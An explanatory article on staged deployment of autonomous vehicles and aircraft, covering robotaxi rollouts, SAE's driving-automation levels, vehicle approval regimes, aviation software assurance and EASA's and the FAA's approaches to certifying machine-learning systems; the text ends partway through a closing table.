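# Staged deployment of autonomous systems in cars and aircraft, and its bearing on regulatory acceptance

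## What it means to deploy autonomy in stages

Staged deployment is the practice of handing a job to an automated system in steps. A robotaxi company, which runs taxis without human drivers, usually starts its software in one part of one city with an employee behind the wheel. Later it removes the employee, admits passengers and lets the cars onto faster roads. Aviation is also introducing autonomy in steps. In 2020 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Garmin's Emergency Autoland, which can take full control of a small aircraft and bring it to a stop on a runway. Garmin pitched it only for emergencies in which the pilot can no longer fly. The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, interviewed the heads of three start-ups, Merlin Labs, Reliable Robotics and Xwing, that want autonomy to become a routine part of flying. Their strategies differ a good deal, but all three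 expect certification and deployment to come in increments.

A *stage* is a period of operation under fixed limits on place, fleet size, task and human supervision. A *gate* is the evidence or permission that a developer needs before the next stage may begin. Either a regulator or the developer may control a gate. When the robotaxi company Waymo arrived in Minneapolis in November 2025, Minnesota had no legislation specific to automated vehicles, only its existing road laws, and Waymo set its own gate. A spokesperson said the company would drop the human driver "once we've validated our technology" on the city's streets, according to Axios' *Waymo debuts in Minneapolis* (2025).

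Developers appear to have no single standard for how much evidence a system needs to pass a gate. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine people who develop or test self-driving systems, each at a different company. One described releases staggered by mileage targets. Others went by requirements they had fixed before testing, by how many driving scenarios the tests had covered, or, where the boundary was unclear, by experience. None offered a universal threshold, and one said that what is "safe enough" remains hard to resolve. Because the sample was small and most interviewees were existing contacts of the researchers, the study cannot show how common each practice is. Song and colleagues also used the interviews to sketch a process in which a system that reaches a gate may go forward, go forward under narrower conditions, return for more testing, or go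 back to the designers. Nobody has yet evaluated that process on a real project.

### The four limits

Stages can differ in who or what performs the task, where and when it is performed, how many vehicles perform it, and how closely people watch.

In a family car with lane-keeping and cruise control, the person at the wheel is still driving, because watching the road is part of driving, and the system only assists. In a robotaxi under test, the software does all the driving, and an employee in the front seat, the *safety driver*, watches for its mistakes and corrects them. The two cars look the same from the pavement, so it is easy to confuse driving with watching. Removing the safety driver does not change what the software does, but it removes the person who could correct its mistakes.

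People can still watch over a car when its software does all of the driving. Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, describe a team of remote staff who can send a car information and direction without taking over the driving.

Evans argues in *Steps to autonomous cars* that when cars will drive themselves depends on where: Phoenix is easier to drive in than San Francisco, San Francisco is easier than Naples, and a motorway is easier than a city centre. A long-haul lorry covers 80 to 90 per cent of its distance on highways, so software that can drive only on highways is still useful, even if a human must drive at each end. Perrone (2025), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, reaches a similar view with a mathematical model in which fenced industrial sites get workable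 autonomy decades before the car that can go anywhere. Perrone runs a company in the business, and the dates depend on rough assumptions, so the ordering is more believable than the dates.

Fleet size is the most obvious limit, and developers can keep it very small. By September 2020 Waymo's software had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, but only 74,000 of these, less than 0.4 per cent, were *rider-only miles*, with no human driver in the vehicle. Early that year the company was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week in Arizona, of which 5 to 10 per cent, or between 50 and 200, were driverless.

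### One rollout from start to finish

Suppose a company brings self-driving taxis to a new city. Its employees first drive the cars by hand to map the streets. The software then drives in a small central area, with a safety driver in the seat. Once the company is satisfied, it sends the cars out empty. This is a big step because nobody on board can intervene, although nobody on board can get hurt either. Next, employees ride as passengers. The company then opens the service to paying customers, adds more cars and expands the service area. It adds faster roads last, where a crash involves far more energy.

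Real rollouts follow this outline loosely. Waymo's rollout in Denver took about a year. The company chose the city in the autumn of 2025 and spent months driving there with humans in the driver's seat. In July 2026 it began giving its employees driverless rides (The Colorado Sun, 2026). By September it was admitting the public, a few at a time from a sign-up list, according to Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026). The rollout in Phoenix, the company's first market, took much longer. Waymo (2022) dates its programme for early riders there to 2017 and fully driverless public rides to 2020.

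Waymo says it can now expand faster because it no longer starts from nothing. Its *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes comparing the software's driving in each new city with a proven baseline and adjusting the software for local peculiarities, which the company says are "becoming fewer with every city". Even so, freeways came late. When *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* appeared in 2022, the driverless service in San Francisco and Phoenix still did not use freeways, which were to be added later.

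A developer can also be at several stages at once, depending on the place and the vehicle. In July 2026 Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that the company would soon remove the human specialist from its cars in four cities. The same post introduced a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, which was starting with a specialist on board. Webb and colleagues explain that Waymo judges readiness for a particular combination of driving conditions, use and vehicle, so it has to judge readiness again when the vehicle changes.

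### The driving task and what surrounds it

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE that also defines six numbered levels of automation. The *driving task* ("dynamic driving task" in the standard) is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what is on it. It does not include deciding where to go. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) points out that the task can continue while the vehicle is stopped. At a red light, for example, the driver or system still has to respond to a pedestrian who steps out. An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task while switched on.

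No ADS on the road today works everywhere. Its *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions its engineers designed it for, such as road types, speeds, weather, daylight and kinds of traffic. A developer may limit a stage to a smaller area than the ODD allows, as Waymo did when it planned to start its Minneapolis tests downtown. Widening the ODD itself takes engineering. Waymo chose Denver partly for its cold weather, and built the vehicle it uses there, the Ojai, with snowier conditions in mind.

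*Fallback* is what happens when the ADS can't keep driving normally, for example because a sensor has failed or fog is thicker than the ODD allows. Under the standard definition, which Standardland's *fallback* entry reproduces, either a person takes over the driving task or the ADS brings the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", such as by pulling over and stopping. If the design relies on a person, that person has to be in the seat, awake and ready, so only a system that can handle its own fallback can drive an empty car.

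UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a *safety case* as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A safety case for a night-time taxi service in one district might begin with the claim that the cars are acceptably safe there. It would then break that claim into smaller ones, such as claims about pedestrians in dark clothing or a failed camera, and support each with test results and road records. If the company adds daytime service or a second district, parts of the argument no longer apply and have to be made again. Webb and colleagues note that UL 4600 requires the developer to show that it has avoided unreasonable risk, since no form of transport avoids all risk.

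### Before the sale or after it

Who reads the safety case, and when, depends on the country. Under *type approval*, the European system for cars, an authority examines a design before anyone may sell the vehicle. *Type approval for vehicles*, from the German car industry association VDA, adds that European authorities can check approved models afterwards, including cars already on the road. Under *self-certification*, the American system, the manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards. The *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2025) from the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), states that the agency issues no type approvals and certifies no vehicles. Manufacturers must by law use "reasonable care" in certifying. NHTSA has run its own compliance tests since 1968, and manufacturers that break the rules face civil penalties, but the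 tests and penalties come after the manufacturer's declaration.

In the United States, an aircraft design needs *type certification*, an authority's approval before the design enters service, so Garmin had to seek FAA approval for Autoland before it could enter service. A car maker, by contrast, can sell a new automated feature without NHTSA's approval if the vehicle meets existing standards.

A type-approval authority can keep a gate closed until it receives the evidence, but a regulator that relies on self-certification usually sees the evidence only after the cars are in traffic. Any earlier permission then has to come from a state, as with California's permits, or from the developer's own managers, as in Minneapolis.

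Since June 2026, a set of United Nations rules has applied across both regulatory systems. These are the first global rules for fully driverless systems, and they came from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments negotiate common vehicle standards. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must build its approval around a safety case, show that its system is at least as safe as a competent human driver, and collect and report safety data after approval, which is called *in-service monitoring*. The United States backed the rules, but this does not make them American law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explained before the vote that each country must still take them through its own process. The law firm Sidley,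 in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), thought that the United States would almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. Part of the difficulty is probably that federal law requires a vehicle safety standard to be objective, which in practice tends to mean a test with a threshold, while a safety case is an argument that somebody has to judge.

### What staging is supposed to achieve

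Supporters of staging make three claims for it. The most basic is that it limits harm while little is known about how the system can fail. Nobody can predict every way a new system will fail, and a fault that turns up in twenty cars in one district, with someone ready to brake, will hurt fewer people than the same fault in twenty thousand. Waymo's reviews reflect this reasoning. Webb and colleagues write that the company reviews the removal of the trained operator in the most detail, because the operator had been one of the protections.

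Staging is also supposed to produce evidence that regulators can use. Practitioners interviewed by Song and colleagues repeatedly complained of a gap between simulation and reality, even in details such as how surfaces reflect light, and only driving on real streets can show how wide that gap is. The UN rules call for real-world trials alongside simulation and track tests. A developer can hardly supply such trials without first operating somewhere on limited terms.

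People may also come to accept the cars through familiarity, after watching them go by for a year or riding in one. Waymo says that growth "requires earning the trust of those we seek to serve", and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists stronger trust among governments, industry and the public as an aim of the new rules. Both are statements of intent, one from a company that sells rides and the other from an organisation presenting its own regulation.

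The goals of limiting harm and learning from each stage conflict to some extent. A stage small enough to endanger few people also provides little information, because serious crashes are rare and a small fleet may go a long time without one, whether or not it is safe.

The main worry about staging is that the middle stages may be more dangerous than either end. A person who is driving has to pay attention, and a car that handles its own fallback needs nobody's attention. In the middle stages, a person with little else to do must watch a system that rarely makes mistakes and take over within seconds when it does. Evans observes that people are bad at taking control of a fast-moving car without notice, and reports the view of some that very simple assistance is safer than the more capable kind because the driver is never in doubt about who is driving. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's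 self-driving car project, came to a similar conclusion. Webb and colleagues write that its early tests of systems that relied on human intervention persuaded it to build only systems that need no human driver. Waymo still puts a person in the front seat when it starts in each new city, but unlike the owner of a partly automated car, that person is a trained employee working under a programme to manage fatigue.

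## The levels of driving automation

Engineers, journalists and legislators usually rate a car's automation from 0 to 5. The numbers come from J3016, the SAE standard that also defines the driving task. SAE first issued it in 2014, taking most of the scheme from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and adding a top level for a system that can drive anywhere. The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (September 2026), keeps the numbers but replaces their short names with plainer descriptions. Level 2, once "partial driving automation", is now "Driver support for steering AND speed", with continual supervision by the driver. SAE warns that these descriptions are not the definitions, which depend on how a feature's designers divided the driving between a person and a machine.

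### Four questions

A level applies to a single feature, such as motorway cruising or automatic parking, and only while that feature is on. The previous (2021) edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* defines the levels at length. In practice, the definitions can be reduced to four questions.

The first two levels depend on who steers and who controls the speed. A feature is at Level 0 if the driver does both, and at Level 1 if the system does one of them. To count as Level 1, the system must do the job continuously and respond to what happens around the car. Automatic emergency braking is therefore Level 0, because it acts only for a moment. Conventional cruise control is also Level 0, because it holds its speed regardless of what the car in front does.

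If a system controls both steering and speed, its level depends on who watches the road. If the driver has to look out for hazards and correct the system's mistakes, it is a Level 2 feature. If the system also watches for hazards and responds to them, it is performing the whole driving task, so it is an automated driving system (ADS) and its level is at least 3.

Level 3 and Level 4 differ in who handles the fallback. At Level 3 a person need not watch the road but must be ready to take over when the system issues a request. The system must keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. SAE International compares this readiness to noticing a ringing telephone, which people can do without listening for it. The person must also notice an obvious breakdown, such as a burst tyre, even if the system gives no warning. A Level 4 system needs no such person because it can bring the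 car to a safe stop itself when necessary. A feature that can pull over on its own where there is a clear hard shoulder, but needs a person to take over where there isn't one, is still Level 3.

The ODD distinguishes Level 4 from Level 5. A Level 4 system handles its own fallback but works only in certain places or conditions. A Level 5 system must also be able to drive wherever a typically skilled person could. It can still qualify if it cannot handle a flooded road or a white-out, since a person could not drive there either, or if it stops at a national border for legal rather than technical reasons.

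| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | ODD | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable | Volvo's City Safety emergency braking |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited | Toyota's Dynamic Radar Cruise Control, used alone |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited | General Motors' Super Cruise |
| 3 | System | System | Person, on request | Limited | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot |
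| 4 | System | System | System | Limited | Waymo's robotaxis |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited | None |

Level 5 has no product. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo Cars Are Level 4 Automation ...*, describes it as hard to achieve.

The biggest change for the person in the driver's seat comes between Levels 2 and 3. NHTSA sums up Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor", while at Level 3 the system drives and the person must be available to take over. In a chart for the public, SAE International (2021) tells people using features up to Level 2 that they are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering".

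### What a level leaves out

SAE International says that the level numbers imply no order of merit, sophistication or deployment. Airport people movers, for example, have run at Level 4 for decades, on fixed courses behind barriers that keep everything else out. A Level 3 feature that drives in mixed traffic and bad weather has a much harder job. Similarly, a Level 2 car that handles most of a city's junctions under supervision may have far more capable software than a Level 4 shuttle that goes up and down one street. The shuttle has the higher number because its maker designed it to handle its own failures on that street, whereas the car's maker left that to the driver.

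Developers need not go through the levels in order either, and Waymo aimed straight for Level 4.

Most of a staged rollout takes place within a single level. Waymo's system has been Level 4 from its first tests with a safety driver through its driverless service on freeways. SAE International says it is incorrect to classify a Level 4 design as Level 2 just because a test driver is supervising it. A robotaxi's Level 4 classification therefore doesn't indicate how many cars the company is running or whether employees are aboard.

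A level does not indicate how safe a system is. A system that drives badly can still be Level 4. SAE International states in the 2026 edition that the document is not a safety standard. Binding requirements come from other sources, such as UN Regulations 157, 171 and 185.

### Hard cases

Some cars can drive from one address to another, through junctions and traffic lights, but require the person at the wheel to watch the whole way. The best-known example, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is Level 2, although it may feel like a robotaxi to someone in the back seat. *Driving Automation Definitions*, an online guide to the standard, gives the rule: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". A driver who reads a book instead still has the role of driver but is not performing it properly.

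The door-to-door car does not quite fit the definition of Level 2. SAE assumes that a Level 2 feature needs a supervisor because it cannot recognise or respond to some events. If the software came to respond to practically every event, a critic could argue that it was no longer Level 2, even though the maker still required supervision.

A robotaxi with an employee in the front passenger seat, as in Tesla's Austin service when it began in 2025, is harder to assign to a level. Under SAE's definitions, a driver need not sit at the controls. A "remote driver" can operate the vehicle from any other position, including from inside it. In one of SAE's examples, a person on the back seat holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks itself, and lets go if a dog walks into its path. That person completes the driving task by watching for hazards, so the parking feature is Level 2.

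A robotaxi with an employee on board is Level 2 if its design requires the employee to watch the traffic and stop the car when it makes a mistake. It is Level 3 if the employee only has to take over when the system alerts them. It is Level 4 if the employee is there only for testing and the finished service will run without one. Having a stop button does not determine the level, because under the standard, people in a driverless car still count as passengers if they have an emergency stop lever.

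When a car has remote staff, its level depends on whether they advise the system or drive the car. SAE International describes a Level 4 car that stops because a large object is in its lane. A remote worker looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. The system still does all the steering, braking and watching, so it stays at Level 4. It also stays at Level 4 if the worker supplies a new path around roadworks. Waymo's remote staff advise its cars in this way.

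However, a system that sometimes relies on a remote person to perform the fallback is Level 3, even if nobody is on board. If a delivery vehicle develops a fault, parks itself safely at the roadside and then waits for a remote driver to steer it back to the yard, it is still Level 4, because it completed the fallback before the driver took over.

SAE worked out these human roles over several editions of its standard. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) traces how the standard began as a technical vocabulary and expanded to cover the people involved. SAE did not revise its definition of a vehicle built for driverless operation until 2021, when it allowed for a Level 3 vehicle with a remote person ready to take over.

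### Who assigns the level

In each of these cases, the level depends on what the maker intends. According to SAE International, no test or set of tests can conclusively establish a feature's level. A test can show how often a car brakes for pedestrians, but not whether the maker expects a person to watch for them. The level reflects the design and the instructions to the user, and it does not change when the machine or the person falls short. A Level 5 system does not automatically drop to Level 4 because it encounters one road it cannot handle. Someone who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature is still the person meant to take over.

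The level of automation does not change with every software error or lapse of attention, because drivers need to know their job before they set off.

It also gives makers considerable freedom. Suppose two companies have equally good software, and each has a person at the wheel watching it. One company is testing a future robotaxi and declares Level 4, while the other is selling a car to the public and declares Level 2. Both can be right, although a bystander would see both cars behave the same way.

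The declaration can have legal consequences because some American states have defined "autonomous" vehicles as those at roughly Level 3 or above. A company might avoid such a law by declaring Level 2 while its advertising encourages buyers to think the car drives itself. Critics can cite the advertising, the owner's manual or the company's plans as evidence that it intended a higher level, but the standard is voluntary and has no measurement that would settle the dispute.

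This arrangement has drawbacks for drivers. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020), which attacks the levels as a basis for design and regulation, objects to both the rule on design intent and the rule that one system can offer features at several levels. It argues that together these rules give drivers more states to keep track of and more uncertainty about them. A single car might have cruise control at Level 1, motorway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and valet parking at Level 4. The person's duties would change whenever the car switched from one feature to another.

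### Criticisms and rival schemes

People tend to read numbers from 0 to 5 as a ladder. In the 2021 edition, SAE denies that the levels form a hierarchy, but it weakens that denial in its account of how they came about, which describes distinctions that "provide for a step-wise progression through the levels". SAE also offers "category" as an alternative to "level", and "category" would have suited its argument better.

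The treatment of the ODD is a more serious weakness. SAE International acknowledges that what a system does and where it does it are independent, and that it merged the two into one set of numbers for simplicity. It addresses this by stating both, as in "Level 4, at low speeds in designated urban centres". In conversation people drop the second half, so "Level 4" can mean a parking function, a campus shuttle or a city-wide taxi service.

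*A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) reports a proposal to split Level 4 into five categories by type of road, from dedicated guideways and expressways to disorganised areas with little structure. The paper itself proposes describing each application by its domain, level and technological readiness. This suits staged deployment better than the level alone, because a developer usually reaches the next stage by widening the domain or showing that the system is readier, without changing the level.

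Other critics care more about what drivers understand. In *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argues that consumers should be able to grasp what a feature can and cannot do from a single picture, and that J3016 cannot provide one. He proposes four modes based on who is responsible for driving, for driving safely and for other aspects of safety. In the assistive mode, a person drives with some help. In the supervised mode, the car drives but the person remains responsible for safety on the road. In the automated mode, the person is responsible only for the other aspects of safety, and in the autonomous mode for no aspect of safety. The door-to-door car that needs watching belongs in the supervised mode, whose name makes the driver's role clear.

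The chief executive and chief technology officer of Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, have proposed a still simpler scheme for consumer cars, based on whether drivers must keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Its four categories are eyes on and hands on, eyes on and hands off, eyes off and hands off, and no driver. Buyers can understand these at once, and they separate hands-on from hands-off supervision, both of which can count as Level 2. But as *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* points out, the scheme does not address the ODD, so it does not fix the main weakness of the levels.

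Some of the confusion comes from what others write about the standard rather than from SAE itself. *SAE J3016 User Guide* (2021) says these accounts are too often misleading or plainly wrong, and calls for particular care in regulations. One common mistake is to think that a Level 3 user has to spot hazards the system has missed, which is the driver's job at Level 2.

Defenders of the levels would rather fix them than replace them. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) accepts that some of the criticism is reasonable but considers the levels a solid basis to build on. SAE has deliberately kept J3016 general. A person involved in the work told SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), that the document is like a constitution, with other SAE documents covering details such as manoeuvres and testing.

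The levels also have the advantage of already being widely used. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023) repeats the complaints that they are ambiguous and reflect an engineer's point of view more than a user's, but finds that no alternative is as widely accepted. SAE International partly addressed these criticisms in its 2026 edition. The new descriptions state when drivers must supervise or take over, and those for Levels 3 and 4 include the words "under defined conditions", so the label itself now shows that the domain is limited.

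## The levels of automation in aircraft

Aircraft certification starts from the harm that a function's failure could cause, whereas SAE's levels for cars describe how a person and a machine divide the driving. An autopilot and a fuel gauge go through the same kind of assessment, although one flies the aircraft and the other only informs the pilot. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) added a scale for autonomy only in the past few years, and it covers only systems that use artificial intelligence.

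### Grading a function by the harm it could do

An aircraft maker works out how each function could fail and puts each failure into one of five classes. For large aeroplanes, the European guidance AMC 25.1309 defines the classes and the probability allowed for each. The class also determines how strictly developers must apply DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, which has five levels of its own.

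| Failure class | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | DO-178C level | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No limit | E | 0 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000, as a guide | D | 26 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
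| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |

The figure of one in a billion comes from rough arithmetic. Historical records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that a large aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that total. The choice of a hundred was arbitrary, according to the guidance. A separate rule forbids any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. Targets for small aircraft are less strict, and for the simplest single-engine types, FAA guidance has accepted a catastrophic failure rate of one per million flight hours.

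These probabilities suit parts that break at a measurable rate, but software does not wear out. A faulty program fails whenever it receives the inputs that trigger the error, and nobody can say in advance how often that will be. DO-178C therefore requires more thorough work as the possible harm grows, rather than setting a failure rate. Even for Level A software, which goes through the strictest process, nobody has measured a failure rate of one in a billion. At Level C, tests must run every statement in the program. At Level B they must also produce every outcome of every decision, and at Level A they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. The higher levels also require more checks by someone other than the author.

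### Why learned software fits badly

DO-178C relies on tracing requirements to code. For example, an aircraft may need a warning that sounds if it descends below a certain height with its wheels up. That requirement leads to one for the warning system, then to one for its software, and then to a few lines of code that compare the height with a threshold. A reviewer can follow the chain in both directions to check that every requirement has code and that no code lacks a requirement.

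A neural network that finds runways in camera images has no such chain of requirements. Engineers can require it to locate the runway to within a few metres, but they do not write the rules it uses. Training sets thousands of numerical weights, none of which corresponds to a requirement. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) describes the links between the levels of requirements as broken. The FAA adds that a network's anomalous behaviour may be impossible to identify in advance, which undermines the usual analysis of how each component could fail.

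Code coverage tests also lose most of their value. A typical image network performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions on every image, so a single photograph can exercise almost all of its code. Full coverage is therefore weak evidence of how the network will handle a wet runway at dusk.

The difficulty is in assessing what the network has learned. The chip and code that run it are conventional, and the FAA expects to assess them largely by conventional methods.

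EASA's approach is "learning assurance", which shifts much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. In its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), EASA asks companies seeking approval to show that their data are correct and representative, and that the trained model performs well on data it has not seen and is robust in all foreseeable conditions. The model must also be frozen at approval, so it cannot keep learning in service.

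The applicant has to define an ODD for the learned component and show that testing has left no dangerous gaps in it. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing the ODD into small boxes, each covering a narrow range of every parameter, and checking the data and the model's stability in each. For a landing camera, the parameters might include distance, height, angle of approach, sun position and haze. But ten parameters with ten ranges each produce ten billion boxes, far more than anyone could fill with data from real approaches.

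The FAA and NASA are exploring a different kind of argument, in which the applicant would have to establish that the intended behaviour is right, that the system delivers it, and that anything else the system does is harmless. The FAA calls this last requirement "innocuity" and considers it the biggest challenge for AI. One possible safeguard is a simpler conventional system that monitors the network's output and takes over if it leaves safe limits. The FAA asks why, if the backup can guarantee safety, it isn't the primary system. A reasonable answer for some functions is that the backup may be safe but unable to complete the task, as when it abandons every doubtful approach and climbs away instead of landing.

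### EASA's AI levels

EASA's scale has three main levels: assistance, teamwork with a human, and advanced automation. They follow the order in which most manufacturers plan to introduce AI. The scale draws on a model that Raja Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000, which separates gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The sublevels depend largely on authority, which EASA defines as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

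At Level 1 the pilot makes every decision. A Level 1A system gathers, organises or predicts information. A Level 1B system also helps the pilot choose what to do, even if the choice is only whether to accept or correct a suggested radio frequency. The pilot's job changes little at 1A, but at 1B it includes judging the system's suggestions. The applicant therefore has to think harder about what the pilot needs to know to judge each one, and how quickly.

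At Level 2 the system can carry out actions and decide on some of them. At Level 2A the pilot keeps full authority and must be able to cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. In EASA's example, the aircraft reaches the height where a pilot must commit to landing or climb away, and the system decides to go ahead with the landing. The pilot can still overrule it. The applicant must design the controls and displays so that the pilot can supervise the system in the time available.

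Level 2B gives the system some authority of its own. EASA imagines a "virtual co-pilot" in an aircraft with a reduced crew, which talks with the pilot and reassigns tasks between them during the flight. The pilot no longer checks each decision but still monitors the system, can intervene in every action and remains accountable for the flight. The applicant must also show that the pilot and system maintain shared situational awareness.

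At Level 3, the human stops supervising continuously. At Level 3A, a person, possibly far away, can override the system when an alert shows that safety requires it. EASA gives the example of an operator who oversees a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. The operator relies on the applicant's alerts, because there may be no other reason to look at that drone. At Level 3B, nobody can step in, so the applicant's design has to handle every failure. EASA says that Level 3, unlike Levels 1 and 2, will require rethinking who is accountable.

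The boundary between EASA's Levels 2 and 3 resembles the one between SAE's Levels 2 and 3, since in both schemes the person no longer has to watch constantly. SAE distinguishes Level 4 from Level 5 by where a system can operate, whereas EASA has the applicant declare the operating conditions separately from the level. This avoids one of the main complaints about SAE's level numbers.

EASA also gives applicants less freedom to choose a convenient level. They must justify the level they choose and, if in doubt, take the higher one. A system with several functions gets the level of its most autonomous function and keeps it throughout the flight. Under the 2024 guidance, however, a system without machine learning gets no AI level, so a conventional automatic landing system falls outside the scale even though it can fly the whole approach.

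A system with a low AI level is still subject to the older grading by the harm its failure could cause. For supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples, EASA will at first accept only components at assurance level C or below, which excludes any whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, the limit is level D. In conventional systems, engineers can sometimes justify a lower level for one component by pairing it with an independent one. EASA does not yet allow this for components within the machine-learning part.

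### How far the rules have got

The concept papers are guidance, but EASA can draw on them when it sets conditions for a particular project. Binding rules are taking longer. EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the proposal covered AI-based assistance and human-AI teaming, so it corresponds to Levels 1 and 2.

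Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal is meant to apply the general standards to particular parts of aviation. This will be a large job, because EASA intends to amend rules on subjects including crew licensing, air traffic control and aerodromes.

Level 3 is further behind. In March 2024, EASA expected to publish guidance on it within about two years. It published a draft, Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, on 3 June 2026. EASA (2026) described the draft as an exploration of Level 3 and invited comments until 12 August. The draft also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and systems that reason from explicit knowledge. It is the last concept paper planned under EASA's current AI roadmap, but it is only guidance, and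 NPA 2025-07 does not extend to Level 3.

The draft also adds a Level 0 at the bottom of the scale for AI that processes information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision (EASA, 2026).

An unsigned summary of the draft, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes two ways to oversee Level 3 systems. A remote person could step in after an alert, or an independent technical system could do the monitoring instead of a human. The summary also reports a proposal to lower a system's required assurance level by one step if it makes flying safer overall, unless its failure could be catastrophic. Certification has traditionally given no credit for accidents a system prevents. The proposal could help useful AI get certified, but regulators would have to accept weaker evidence about the system's failures based on an estimate of its benefits.

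The first approvals will probably come at the lowest levels of automation. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named systems that warn of a runway overrun as the most likely first candidates, followed by systems that detect other aircraft.

### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA also wants to start with low-risk uses, but its roadmap has no scale of autonomy. It prefers to apply existing rules on safety, software and human factors wherever they work. It suggests starting with functions whose failure would have minor effects, and with experimental aircraft and small drones, where society accepts more risk than on an airliner. It says assurance level D may be enough on a small drone, even for a system that could cause a loss of control. Companies would take on more critical functions as experience accumulated.

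For now, the FAA agrees on criteria with each applicant through "issue papers" written for that project, and plans to use this experience to develop general guidance. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after approval, from "learning" AI, which changes in service. In July 2024, it thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, and expected learning systems to remain a research subject for more than three years.

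The two agencies also differ over how to describe AI. EASA writes of human-AI teams and a virtual co-pilot. The FAA objects to describing AI as if it were a person and states that AI "cannot be a copilot", although it can perform autopilot functions. The FAA is concerned that such language obscures who is responsible for a task, which in its view is the designer once a machine takes the task over. It is also concerned that the language leads pilots to expect the machine to fail as a human would, when it fails in other ways.

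### Grading the operation

Since the end of 2020, European rules have divided drone flights into three categories according to the risk of the whole operation. In the *open* category, a drone weighing less than 25 kilograms can fly without prior permission if it stays within the pilot's sight, no higher than 120 metres and away from crowds. Most flights that break one of these limits belong to the *specific* category, in which the operator usually assesses the risk and obtains an authorisation from the national authority. The *certified* category covers flights with risks close to those of crewed aviation, such as carrying passengers, and requires both the drone and its operator to be certified.

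The same drone can therefore change category when its operator sends it out of sight or over a crowd. The categories depend partly on where the drone flies and whom it puts at risk, so they resemble the stages of a robotaxi rollout more closely than SAE's or EASA's levels do. Autonomy matters less, though the open category excludes flights in which the pilot cannot intervene.

### One landing aid under each scheme

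EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean studied a system that uses a camera and a neural network to locate the runway and calculate the aircraft's position relative to it. EASA uses a system of this kind as a worked example. The table shows how the system's grade could change depending on how it is used. The failure classes are illustrative, since a real safety assessment would depend on the aircraft, the weather and the other instruments on board. The last column applies SAE's levels only by analogy, because the SAE standard covers only road vehicles.

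| Use of the network | EASA AI level | Plausible worst failure | By SAE's logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays the runway's position to a pilot landing by eye in clear weather | 1A | Minor or major | 0 |
| Also advises the pilot to land or climb away | 1B | Major | 0 |
| Guides the autopilot to landing while the pilot checks each decision | 2A | Catastrophic in fog | 2 |
| Shares the landing with a pilot who supervises | 2B | Catastrophic in fog | 2 |
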